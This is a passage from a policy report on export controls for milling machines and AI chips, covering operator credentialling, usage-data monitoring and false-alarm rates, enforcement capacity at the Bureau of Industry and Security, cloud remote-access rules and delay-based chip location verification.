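The safeguards later became lighter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, a web page from the later 2000s, describes a standard plan that still required access controls and restricted certain nationalities. Companies also had to keep logs for two years, up from at least one year in the 1996 list. But the buyer's own security staff now supervised new accounts and decided which users were acceptable, and the exporter's representatives did not have to be present. Most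 commercial buyers only had to certify the plan themselves. According to the Bureau's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, about 90 percent of licences for the countries concerned came with a standard plan, so in most cases the government was again relying on the buyer to police itself. These documents give no figures for how often the safeguards caught a forbidden user.

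The requirement outlasted the machines it was written for. As of August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* still required a signed safeguard plan with applications to export high-performance computers to many countries. The bureau could therefore ask for user credentialling without inventing a new kind of licence condition. Credentialling would give it better evidence that the buyer was following the safeguard plan.

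### Shared logins and borrowed employees

Suppose a licence allows five named engineers to use a milling machine, and one of them tapes their password to it. Changing the password would help only until the engineer taped up the new one. A fingerprint reader would stop other people from logging in while the engineer was away, but the engineer could still log in and then let an unauthorised colleague take over.

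The machine could require another scan before each job or after a few idle minutes. CSIS suggests that an algorithm inside the product could monitor credentials constantly, which might mean using a camera to monitor the operator's face. Stopping a machine in the middle of a cut could ruin the part, so it makes sense to check between jobs. None of these checks would stop two people determined to evade them together.

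A shared login may not matter much if both people work for the licensed company and the licence does not name individuals. It matters more if the licence excludes particular people, or if investigators later need to know who ran a suspicious job.

An authorised employee working for a prohibited party is harder to catch because every part of the login is genuine. The right engineer touches the reader, the template matches, and the employer is on the approved list, but the engineer then makes a part for a missile company. The 1996 ban on working for restricted nationals covered such work, but a password system could not detect it.

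The Bureau of Export Administration tried to prevent misuse by having people examine the work. It could require a university with many kinds of user to set up a group of experts from different departments. They would review each request to use the computer, limit the computing resources it could use, and report any run that exceeded those limits. A factory could similarly require a second person to approve each job. That would hinder a dishonest employee acting alone, but not one following the company's instructions. In that case, officials would need evidence of what the machine had made, as well as who had logged in.

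### Front companies

A front company hides the party that controls it or benefits from its purchases. Its employees can be who they say they are and still work for someone the licence would exclude. Only a customer-identity check has much chance of detecting this, and only if it covers more than the company's name and address.

Haslam (2026), in *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*, reported that two California companies that bought Nvidia's AI chips had Chinese parents. One had changed its name after the US government blacklisted its parent, and the other was among Nvidia's "preferred partners". The case involved ownership rather than false logins, but a supplier that checked only addresses would have seen two American customers.

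US rules on advanced AI chips already take ownership into account. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that an exporter needs a licence to supply a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries, even if the company itself is located elsewhere.

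A single ownership check before the sale is not enough because a company can change owners afterwards. The stack's signed list of users could expire every few months, and the manufacturer could repeat the check before renewing it. The manufacturer would still depend on company registers and on documents supplied by the customer, since a secure chip cannot detect whether a shareholder is holding shares for someone else.

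Knowing the customer does not prevent every diversion. McDonnell Douglas knew who its Chinese buyer was, and some of its machine tools still went to a military plant. A login could have helped if workers at the military plant had been unable to enrol. But if the buyer controlled enrolment, it could have added them.

### Remote customers of an AI data centre

The login described above assumes that the user is standing next to the machine. An AI data centre may have thousands of customers in many countries, none of whom needs to go near the chips. Even a perfect hardware root of trust would identify only the chip and its software, not the company renting the chip. The data centre's operator could make customers log in, but a customer's programs often connect automatically using digital keys. The customer might also be reselling the computing power.

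Under the supercomputer rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security already required licence applications to state whether there would be remote users, where they were, and how much access they would have. If remote users could run any program, someone responsible for each remote site usually had to sign the safeguard plan too. The bureau defined "computational access" as the ability to create, load or execute a program, which did not include entering a bank transaction into an approved program. Applied to AI, that definition would separate a company that rents chips to train its own model from a person who types questions into a chatbot.

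Those conditions applied only to computers exported under a licence. According to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 that export regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and it repeated that position in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced AI chip without a licence could therefore rent one in another country.

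BIS began to narrow this gap in January 2026, when it relaxed its policy on exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China and Macau. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that applicants had to describe how the recipient would check its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. They also had to list intended remote users in certain countries, including Belarus, China and Cuba.

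The broader change took effect on 19 November 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter has "knowledge" that the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an exporter cannot protect itself by choosing not to check.

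Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for a significant amount at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). For a typical AI chip, TPP is the trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals roughly 760 H100s.

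The rule requires exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in the listed countries. In practice, a data centre has to establish:

- where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters;
- whether the customer is passing computing power on to another company, since the rule covers indirect access;
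- how much computing power the companies in question can use, adding together data centres that operate as a linked system;
- what the work is for, if the customer wants to use the exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop.

A thumbprint would answer none of these questions. They concern companies, and the evidence is in ownership records, contracts and usage accounts.

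If a data centre starts supplying computing power to a Chinese company after receiving the chips, its owner or operator may need a licence even if the original export did not. Data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to such companies have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

A separate part of the Bureau of Industry and Security rule requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements, which gives front companies another reason to appear American.

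The rule has weak points. A company could rent less than the threshold from each of several unconnected data centres, and no single operator would see the total. A reseller could lie about its customers. An operator that asked reasonable questions and received forged documents might not have the "knowledge" that triggers the rule. Operators could share information, which would help with the first problem, but they might be reluctant to show competitors their customer lists.

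### Personal data

Privacy was one of the most common concerns in the CSIS interviews. Reinsch and Benson report that European customers typically insist on having tracking technology disabled because they fear a back door for the US National Security Agency. Adding a fingerprint reader is unlikely to reassure them.

The legal objection in Europe comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law. The GDPR allows personal data to leave the EU under certain conditions, for example if the European Commission has decided that the destination protects the data adequately, so CSIS overstates the law in describing it as preventing such transfers. CSIS was writing in 2021, when the obstacle was greater than it later became. The EU's top court had struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement for transfers to the United States, and the Commission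 did not approve a replacement until 2023.

China's rules are more restrictive. CSIS cites a requirement to store personal information and "important data" in China and, if officials think it necessary, to put the data through a government security review before it leaves the country. A Chinese factory willing to send its login records to an American manufacturer might not be allowed to.

Reinsch and Benson reply that credentials can stay on the product. This answers the narrow objection about exporting fingerprints well, since the manufacturer never needs to receive one. It also reduces the danger from the US CLOUD Act, which requires American cloud providers to comply with government requests for data, because a provider cannot hand over a biometric template that it does not have and cannot obtain.

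The reply doesn't resolve every privacy-law issue. The GDPR treats biometric data used to identify people as especially sensitive, wherever the matching takes place, so a German factory would still need a legal basis for collecting its employees' fingerprints. The factory might prefer hardware keys, even though employees could lend them to each other. The log is also personal data if the factory can connect user 17 to a name, because it shows when a particular employee was working. The machine could send the manufacturer less, perhaps only the licensed company's name and confirmation that an authorised user had logged in.

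Customers would also have to trust the software not to move the templates, because whoever can sign an update could make the software send them abroad. A stronger design would keep the templates inside the security circuit, with no command for reading them out, as Azure Sphere does with its private keys.

The most difficult situation arises after an anomaly, when CSIS expects that the US government would probably require the full stream of data to be available for review. If user 17 had run a suspicious job at three in the morning, an investigator would want to know who user 17 was and whether the finger really belonged to the registered engineer. The answer would be in the factory's records and the machine's secure memory, and a foreign government might have to approve its release. China's Personal Information Protection Law forbids organisations to give personal data stored in China to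 foreign law-enforcement agencies without official permission.

An inspector could examine the records at the factory, as the supercomputer safeguards allowed, so the data would not have to leave the country. But the Chinese government has also restricted such visits. An honest company could volunteer the engineer's name if its government agreed, but a company that was breaking its licence could cite the privacy law and refuse. BIS would then have to decide what to do about the machine without knowing who had used it.

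## Using device data to monitor compliance and assess end users

A login record can identify who is operating a milling machine, but not what part the machine is cutting. CSIS therefore expects the stack to track what the product does as well. This data could help show whether the user obeyed the licence and whether BIS should trust the same user with another machine.

### What a machine can record

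A modern five-axis machine can already measure much of what an inspector would want to know. For *Domain-Aware Hyperdimensional Computing for Edge Smart Manufacturing* (2025), researchers drilled one hole in each of 18 steel blocks. They recorded 15 signals, including load, torque, current, power and position, from the spindle and each of the five axes, giving 90 channels sampled 500 times a second. They trained software on the recordings to classify each hole as too small, too large or about right.

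Ninety channels at 500 readings a second produce 45,000 readings a second. If each reading takes four bytes, one machine running continuously would generate about 15.5 gigabytes a day, and 10,000 machines about 155 terabytes. In practice, a machine would probably send a summary of each job and keep the full recording for a limited time.

The position readings reveal the most. They trace the cutter's path through the metal, so an engineer could in principle work out the shape of the finished part. Load and torque readings give clues about how hard the metal is.

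But the researchers' software had to judge the size of a hole, which is much easier than judging the purpose of a part. *Hyperdimensional Computing for Sustainable Manufacturing* (2025) describes an experiment with a more complex part, but all 18 copies were made from the same steel with the same machine settings. Jobs in a working factory vary more. According to *Tool Breakage Detection using Deep Learning* (2018), a different workpiece, a different tool or even a subtle change in settings may produce completely different data. Data from a new but lawful job could therefore look as unusual as data from a forbidden one.

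### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, an American manufacturer sells a five-axis milling machine to an aircraft-parts factory overseas. The export licence allows the factory to make aluminium wing ribs and brackets for airliners, at one address, with eight named operators.

While building the machine, the manufacturer installs the secure chip, adds the chip's public key to a register, and pairs the chip with the machine's controller and motors. The chip signs every later record. Without these signatures, the factory using the machine could send reports from an ordinary computer that imitated it.

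When the machine arrives, the manufacturer's representative watches the eight operators register their fingerprints. This user credentialling ties each job to a person. Without it, the records would still show what work was done, but the factory could blame a suspicious job on anyone.

For seven months the machine runs on day shifts. After each job it sends a signed summary with the time, user number, spindle load and the cutter's approximate path. The manufacturer's software uses these summaries to establish a pattern of normal use. In the fourth month the factory wins a contract for door hinges. BIS agrees to add them to the licence, and the manufacturer sends a signed update with the new rule. Without cloud updates, the machine would either block the hinge jobs or report every hinge as suspicious, which would soon lead the manufacturer's staff to ignore its reports.

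In the eighth month, the machine cuts four parts at night. The operator has labelled them as brackets, but the torque is too high for aluminium and the cutter's path traces a ring of twisted blades. The control software describes each job and the secure chip signs the description. If the factory could disable the software or the chip, it could keep the night shift's work out of the record.

An unknown person may also have operated the machine. Before the second night job, the fingerprint reader rejected three attempts in a row, then a supervisor logged in and the job began. The person at the reader might have been a weapons engineer, or a new employee whom nobody had enrolled yet. Without credentialling, the manufacturer's only evidence would be an odd-looking part.

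An engineer at the manufacturer reviews the alert. The part looks like a bladed disc, which compresses air in the jet engines of both airliners and fighters. The factory says it is making samples for a civil engine company and sends a purchase order. None of the four components can establish whether the order is genuine. They can only supply evidence, which will go unread unless someone who understands it has the job of reviewing it.

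The manufacturer reports the matter to BIS and attaches the chip's signed records and the factory's explanation. BIS can check the signatures itself, so it does not have to take either company's word for what the machine recorded.

According to CSIS, BIS can respond by continuing to monitor the machine, questioning the end user, or sending an enforcement team. An update could also block the machine from making bladed discs during the inquiry while still letting the factory make ribs. The kill switch would stop all work, and CSIS's interviewees thought the government should decide whether to use it. Without a kill switch or a mandatory update, BIS could threaten to refuse future licences, but that would not stop the machine.

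BIS sends an officer, who finds the discs and confirms that the civil customer exists. The factory has still broken its licence.

### Violations and risk

Compliance monitoring checks whether a user has broken a licence condition, while end-user risk assessment estimates how likely a user is to break one. In the invented case, the factory clearly broke a condition, because its licence did not cover discs. Its risk is harder to judge, because it mislabelled four jobs and may have let a stranger near the machine, but it also answered questions and was apparently making civil parts.

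A factory could also obey every condition while a missile company bought a controlling share in it. Its production log would look the same as before, but BIS would have good reason to worry.

The two tasks also require different amounts of evidence. BIS has to establish that a violation took place before it can fine a company, but it can refuse the company another machine if it judges that the risk is too high. An unexplained night shift might be enough for a refusal but not for a fine.

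If the factory applies for a second machine two years later, BIS could use the stack to review two years of jobs on the first. It might then allow a wider range of parts, require more frequent checks, or refuse the application. Under a paper licence, BIS might know only that the first machine arrived and that an officer once saw it.

That would work only if licensing officials could find the record. BIS already requires its staff to add a company to a watch list if an official cannot complete an end-use check. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which examined controls on exports to Russia and Belarus, reviewed 94 such checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Staff had never added the companies in 15 of them and had taken 706 days to add the company in another.

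A clean record is weak evidence that a buyer is not a patient adversary, even if officials see it. Suppose that of 100 buyers, 90 are honest, five are careless, and five are adversaries who plan to behave well until they have all the machines they want. After two years, 95 percent of the honest buyers have a clean record, and the rest have unresolved false alarms. Only 20 percent of the careless buyers have a clean record. The patient adversaries act exactly like honest buyers, so 95 percent of them also have a clean record.

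On average, 85.5 honest buyers, 1 careless buyer and 4.75 patient adversaries would then have clean records. The careless share would fall from 5 percent to about 1 percent, but the adversaries' share would rise slightly, from 5 to 5.2 percent. A longer record would not help, because it could not change the ratio of adversaries to honest buyers.

An adversary could use the licensed machine as permitted, for airliner parts, and move its weapons work to the older machines this freed up. To detect this, BIS would need evidence from outside the machine, such as ownership records, intelligence or an unannounced visit to the rest of the factory.

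### False alarms

If most owners obey their licences, even a good detector will produce many false alarms. Suppose that 10,000 exported machines contain the stack and that their owners misuse 1 percent of them, or 100, in a given year. The software detects 95 percent of the misused machines and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 9,900. It produces 95 true alerts and 198 false ones, or 293 in all. The proportion of alerts that are true is

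95 / (95 + 198) ≈ 32 percent.

About two in three alerts would therefore lead to an honest customer.

A second signal, such as a series of rejected logins, could reduce false alerts. Suppose it appears on 80 percent of misused machines and 5 percent of the others, and the manufacturer reports only machines with both signals. If the signals are independent, 76 of the 95 true alerts and about 10 of the 198 false ones remain. The proportion of true alerts rises to about 88 percent, but the manufacturer misses 24 of the 100 misused machines instead of 5.

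Independence here means that, among lawfully used machines, those that set off the first signal are no more likely than the others to set off the second, and that the same is true among misused machines. This is doubtful for milling machines, because a single lawful event can set off both signals. When a factory takes on a new kind of work, the machine makes unfamiliar parts and the factory may bring in unenrolled specialists.

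| What the manufacturer reports | True alerts | False alerts | Proportion true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines with the first signal | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Machines with both signals, if independent | 76 | about 10 | 88% |
| Machines with both, if half of the false alerts set off the second signal | 76 | 99 | 43% |
| Machines with both, if all of the false alerts set off the second signal | 76 | 198 | 28% |

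In the last row, the second signal removes 19 true alerts and no false ones. Dependence between the signals on the misused machines matters much less, because with detection rates of 95 and 80 percent, both signals must flag between 75 and 80 of the 100 machines.

The manufacturer could call the customer after one signal and report to BIS after two, rather than ignore every machine with only one. It could also look for signals with different causes, such as the cutter's path and the factory's metal purchases.

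The share of alerts that are true also depends heavily on how common misuse is. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General counted 676 end-use checks related to Russia and Belarus for fiscal years 2022 and 2023, and officials rated 38 of them, or 5.6 percent, as unfavourable. If the owners of 5.6 percent of the machines misused them, about 74 percent of the first signal's alerts would be true. In the State Department's similar programme for defence exports, slightly less than a third of the cases closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. But officials tend to check shipments that look risky, so misuse among all buyers is probably less common. If owners misused only 1 machine in 1,000, fewer than 5 percent of the alerts would be true.

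If the software wrongly flagged 2 percent of lawfully used machines every month instead of every year, it would flag about 2,100 of them at least once during a year, assuming each month's errors were independent.

The error rates in this example are assumptions, and measured rates are scarce even for AI chips. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model in a cooperative setting. Nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work. Accuracy is also different from the detection rate. Software that flagged none of the 10,000 milling machines would be 99 percent accurate but would catch nobody. Ansari found no published false-alarm rates for attempts to detect AI training from power consumption.

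### Who receives the data

The people CSIS interviewed in government and industry thought the manufacturer should receive and interpret the data and report anomalies to the government, which would then decide what to do. BIS could make such reporting a licence condition.

The manufacturer has the advantage of understanding its own product. Four of the signals in *Hyperdimensional Computing for Sustainable Manufacturing* were proprietary to the machine, so an outsider might struggle to interpret them. Most of the current and former officials CSIS interviewed said the licensing agencies lacked both the staff and the technical ability to analyse such data, especially in large volumes. One asked how "a guy with a gun and a badge" could know what the ones and zeros meant. CSIS expects that the Commerce Department would need technical help from other agencies if the government received the data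 directly.

Customers would probably also prefer the government to receive as little data as possible. The cutter's path can be a trade secret, since it may reflect years of work on how to cut a difficult part quickly without damaging it. Companies told CSIS they feared leaks of this "secret sauce". Officials were keen to access the data, and some interviewees expected even agencies with no responsibility for monitoring it to seek it.

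Sending the data to the manufacturer only partly solves this problem. Hackers could steal it there, and CSIS warns that a host government such as China's could obtain it secretly or under its own laws. If the manufacturer used an American cloud provider, the US government could request the data under the CLOUD Act. That law already worries Europeans. In September 2021, France's cybersecurity chief argued that critical industries in the EU should exclude American cloud providers.

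European customers insist on having tracking disabled, which is a problem for monitoring as well as for sales. If many honest factories switched off their data, a machine that stopped sending data would no longer attract attention. BIS could forbid customers to disable the stack, but some might then buy from another country. Others would accept the stack if they had no alternative. CSIS's interviewees said that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, among others, had decided that more production capacity was worth invasive surveillance.

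A more serious objection to relying on the manufacturer is its conflict of interest. It may lose any customer it reports, and it may need to hire staff to examine data that can only cause it trouble. McDonnell Douglas did warn the government about its diverted machine tools, but exporters can also break the rules themselves. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026) cites a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over the illegal transshipment of chipmaking equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security reports that in March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro and two others with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. If the charges are true, sending usage data only to Super Micro would have been a poor safeguard.

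As a compromise, the machine could send its daily log to the manufacturer and only the log's fingerprint to BIS. The fingerprint would reveal almost nothing about the factory's work. If BIS later demanded the log, it could recalculate the fingerprint and detect any change. Numbering the logs would also let BIS notice a missing day. However, the manufacturer could still ignore a suspicious job in the log.

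Congress has considered a similar division of work for AI chips. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the U.S. Congress, would require licence holders to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user, or had been the target of tampering. A June version from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would instead let the Commerce Department require a report whenever a security mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been illegally diverted, once there had been reasonable time for checks or repairs. A company might then have to report a chip simply because it had lost its connection. BIS would learn of more diversions but also receive more false alarms. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), negotiators were considering the Act as part of the annual defence bill in mid-November.

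Chip factories already have a comparable role. A rule issued in January 2025 gave them the main responsibility for collecting and reporting information about the companies that design the chips they make, as CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains. The paper expresses doubt about whether BIS had the capacity to enforce the rule.

### Can BIS handle the reports?

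BIS has grown but is still small. GAO counted 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, up from 403 in 2013, and found that the agency had no long-term workforce plan. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that its enforcement unit had 299 positions and that the 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas had more cases and leads than they could handle. He was requesting 669 positions and 65 overseas officials, so he had a reason to emphasise the shortage. The request for the whole agency was for 1,077 positions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, including 38 specialised engineers, who would be the staff most likely to be able to interpret a milling machine's data.

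Officers at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88 percent of the Bureau of Industry and Security's 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal year 2025. If there were 25 such officers, each did about 65 checks. At that rate, visiting all 293 machines in the example would take four or five officers a year, and visiting the 86 with two independent signals would take one officer about 16 months. That workload seems manageable, but it covers only one type of product, and establishing what a machine had made would take longer than confirming that it was in the building.

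CSIS argues that monitoring would be fairly easy if the stack covered few products, because the companies involved usually take on only a handful of new end users each year. But milling machines can last for decades, so the number under observation would grow every year even if sales stayed the same.

BIS's computer systems could be a greater obstacle than its staffing. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that staff relied on manual searches and spreadsheets to choose shipments for end-use checks, and that their systems could not merge data from several sources or select checks using risk-based alerts. In a sample of 157 checks, 111 lacked supporting documents in the central system, and staff could not find any documents for seven of those. A signed log would be little use if someone saved it in a private folder and then left the agency. The findings cover fiscal years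 2022 and 2023, and the office reports that BIS plans to overhaul its systems.

The stack could reduce some of this work, since each alert would already be linked to a particular machine and licence. But manufacturers would often need advice on whether an unusual part was worth reporting, and that advice may be hard to get. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes a Commerce Department that is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry.

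### Automated and human review

Many of the people CSIS interviewed had profound concerns about relying on technology for compliance. A person may notice signs of military use that software misses. CSIS gives the example of wing spars, the long beams that support an aircraft's wings. Engineers who saw one could tell whether it was for a civilian or a military aircraft, but they would find it harder to tell from a data stream.

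People must also decide in advance what the software should treat as misuse. According to CSIS, engineers would have to consider everything a product could make and write software that detects both minute deviations and large changes in output. They would need expertise in export controls as well as in the machine, and someone would have to keep checking their work.

Automation could also weaken the habits that make companies obey the rules. A sales manager who expects the machine to report any problem may stop asking why a bracket factory needs such a precise machine.

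CSIS replies that paper records are hardly trustworthy, since foreign firms can fabricate them and officials seldom check them. Recent smuggling cases support this. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes charges from November 2025 against four people who allegedly bought AI chips for China through a Florida company, Janford Realtor. They are accused of using fake contracts to make it appear that the buyers were in Malaysia and Thailand. A signed production log would be harder to forge than a contract, because a factory would have to spoof the sensors or defeat the secure chip.

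This is a good argument for replacing quarterly reports with device data, but not for replacing visits. An engineer in the factory can look at the wing spar, ask who ordered it and notice the other machines in the room. It makes sense to have people judge the cases that software flags.

However, reviewers may judge badly if most alerts are false. In the example with one signal, a reviewer who dismissed every alert would be right two times out of three. The manufacturer could test its reviewers by adding simulated violations to the alerts they review. Inspectors would also need to visit some machines that had never caused an alert, because otherwise nobody would know how many violations the software missed.

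## How the stack differs from location tracking

The milling machine in the invented case never left its licensed factory, so a location check would not have flagged the bladed discs. Location verification means obtaining hard-to-falsify evidence of where a device is. It can help establish whether the device is somewhere its export licence allows, but not who is using it, who that person works for, or what they are doing with it.

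Location is still worth checking, because much smuggling consists of shipping goods to a forbidden country. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The true number is very uncertain, since researchers have to extrapolate from detected schemes. Chips often change hands several times before they reach the end user, and each sale is a chance to divert them.

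Most recent work on location verification concerns AI chips, which the CSIS report excluded. But the leading method needs only a network connection and a private key that the owner cannot read, so in principle it would also work on a milling machine with a secure chip.

### Satellite positioning

GPS can usually place a device to within 3 to 100 metres, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. It works poorly in data centres because the signals are too weak to get through the walls, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The owner could run a cable from a rooftop antenna to the servers, but the chip would then depend on whatever signal the owner sent down the cable.

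That signal is easy to fake, with equipment that IAPS says can cost as little as $200. A device can also estimate its position from nearby phone masts and wifi routers, but those signals are insecure too, and the chip would probably need an antenna. IAPS thinks such methods might be enough for a company that is very worried about getting caught, but not for an owner with a strong reason to cheat.

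American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI chips, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A hidden tracker helps investigators follow one suspicious shipment, but a smuggler who finds it can remove it.

### Timing a signed reply

Delay-based location verification, also called ping-based verification, relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. It adds a stopwatch to the attestation exchange:

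1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts timing.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server stops timing and checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The signal has to go there and back, so the calculation is

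maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Suppose the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. The signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, and light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which would put the chip within 1,000 km. The larger figure is safer because part of the route might be a radio link, and radio signals travel through air at almost the speed of light. The chip is probably much closer than either figure, since cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign its reply.

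For example, an export licence might allow a chip to operate in Kuala Lumpur, where there is a landmark server. The nearest Chinese province is Hainan, whose main island is almost 1,900 km away. A reply within 10 milliseconds would rule out the chip being there. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, would take at least about 17 milliseconds to reply, however good its connection.

A quick reply proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may only mean that the network is busy. The server can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest result, since a chip in Kuala Lumpur should eventually return a quick reply.

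Adding delay does not help a smuggler, because it only makes the chip look farther away. Leaving an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur to respond for a chip in Shenzhen would not help either, because the computer could not sign the random number itself and would have to forward it to Shenzhen and wait. But if the smuggler had extracted the chip's private key, the computer could sign immediately and defeat the test. Location verification therefore depends on the hardware root of trust as much as the rest of the stack does.

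The time the chip takes to sign also complicates the distance calculation. If signing takes 4 milliseconds, a 10-millisecond round trip leaves only 6 for travel, and the light-speed limit falls from 1,500 km to 900 km. The server can safely subtract those 4 milliseconds only if nobody can make the chip sign faster. If an owner cut the signing time to 1 millisecond, the server's calculated limit would be 450 km too small.

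Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. To show that it is not in China, a chip in Hanoi would have to respond to a server there in less than 1 millisecond, which leaves almost no time for signing or network delays. More landmark servers can narrow the area, because the chip has to be within the maximum distance of every server, but they do not remove the delays.

IAPS gives the precision of delay-based methods as roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the calculation and the conditions. This is often enough to identify a country but not a street address. The more precise estimates rely on assumptions about how slowly internet traffic normally moves. If the server assumes that detours and congestion limit signals to 100 km per millisecond, a 10-millisecond round trip implies a distance of at most 500 km. But an owner with a direct private fibre link could send signals at twice the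 assumed speed and be 1,000 km away.

IAPS distinguishes locating a chip anywhere in the world from showing that it is outside a restricted country. Locating a chip anywhere still involves unresolved problems. IAPS thinks checks against smuggling are probably worth adding as soon as possible.

### The H100 demonstration and the cost

Transformer reports a successful demonstration of the method on Nvidia's H100 chips. The landmarks were ordinary servers rented through Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs on Google's computers. This suggests that a government would not have to build a new network of servers from scratch. Petrie, who had examined the H100's documentation, told Transformer that the key needed for location checks is already inside the chip. (The Future of Life Institute, where Petrie works, donates to the organisation that publishes Transformer.)

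The demonstration is good evidence that existing chips can take part in the exchange, but much weaker evidence that the system would catch smugglers. Transformer reports no measured accuracy and describes no attempt by a dishonest owner to fool the system.

IAPS expected a software-only system to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. But Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The two estimates can't be for the same system, and the cheaper one presumably has fewer landmarks or makes more use of existing servers. Even the higher estimate is small compared with the trade the system would police, since the Financial Times found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months.

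*Tracking AI Chips*, a more recent assessment published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is less enthusiastic, calling the cost feasible but "non-trivial". It compared five kinds of method: physical inspections, inspections by post, inspections by video, inventory software and geolocation. It found that only physical inspections and ping-based checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

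The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare ping-based checks with physical inspections. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar in any of them, Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner. This result would be weaker evidence if all the scenarios shared a mistaken assumption, for instance about how often smugglers could defeat the checks. The researchers warn that ping-based checks have serious limitations, and they recommend physical inspections to follow up on the leads the checks produce.

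### Four cases

The four components of the stack in the CSIS proposal do not include a timed location check, and attestation alone does not establish where a machine is. The table compares a timed location check with a working version of the stack without one.

| Case | Location check alone | Stack without a location check |
|---|---|---|
| Someone smuggles the device to a forbidden country | Likely to produce an alert, or silence | Can refuse new operators or stop the device, but may miss a move if the approved operators go with it |
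| A prohibited user works at the approved site | Produces no alert | Can refuse an unenrolled person, but is weak against borrowed logins and front companies |
| An approved user does prohibited work | Produces no alert | May record signs of the work, which someone must interpret |
| The owner moves the device with permission | Produces a false alert if the register is out of date and the move is long enough to detect | Causes no problem unless the licence data ties the device to its old site |

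Suppose a reseller relabels an AI server licensed for Kuala Lumpur and ships it to Shenzhen. If the server responds to the landmark, its replies will always take too long for a server in Kuala Lumpur. If the new owner blocks the replies, officials will know only that the chip has stopped replying, which could also mean that it is in storage or has been scrapped. A location check alone would not stop the chip from working, but an operating licence could, because the chip would need a new one when the old one expired.

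The stack would do worse if a company moved a licensed milling machine to a military plant and sent its enrolled operators along. Every login would look correct, so the manufacturer would have to notice that the machine was making different parts. A timed location check might reveal a move of hundreds of kilometres, but almost certainly not a move across town.

Location is least useful when the wrong person uses a device in the right place. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of an AI chip in Singapore, which might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A location check that times the chip's replies would give the same result in both cases. A fingerprint reader on a milling machine could keep an unenrolled engineer from using the controls, but it would do little about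 a data centre's remote customers.

The strongest argument for collecting production data is that it can expose an approved user doing a prohibited job. In the invented case, the cutter's path revealed that the user was making the discs. Ansari rated methods of attesting to an AI chip's workload as still needing research, so relying on location checks alone currently loses less information for AI chips than it would for milling machines.

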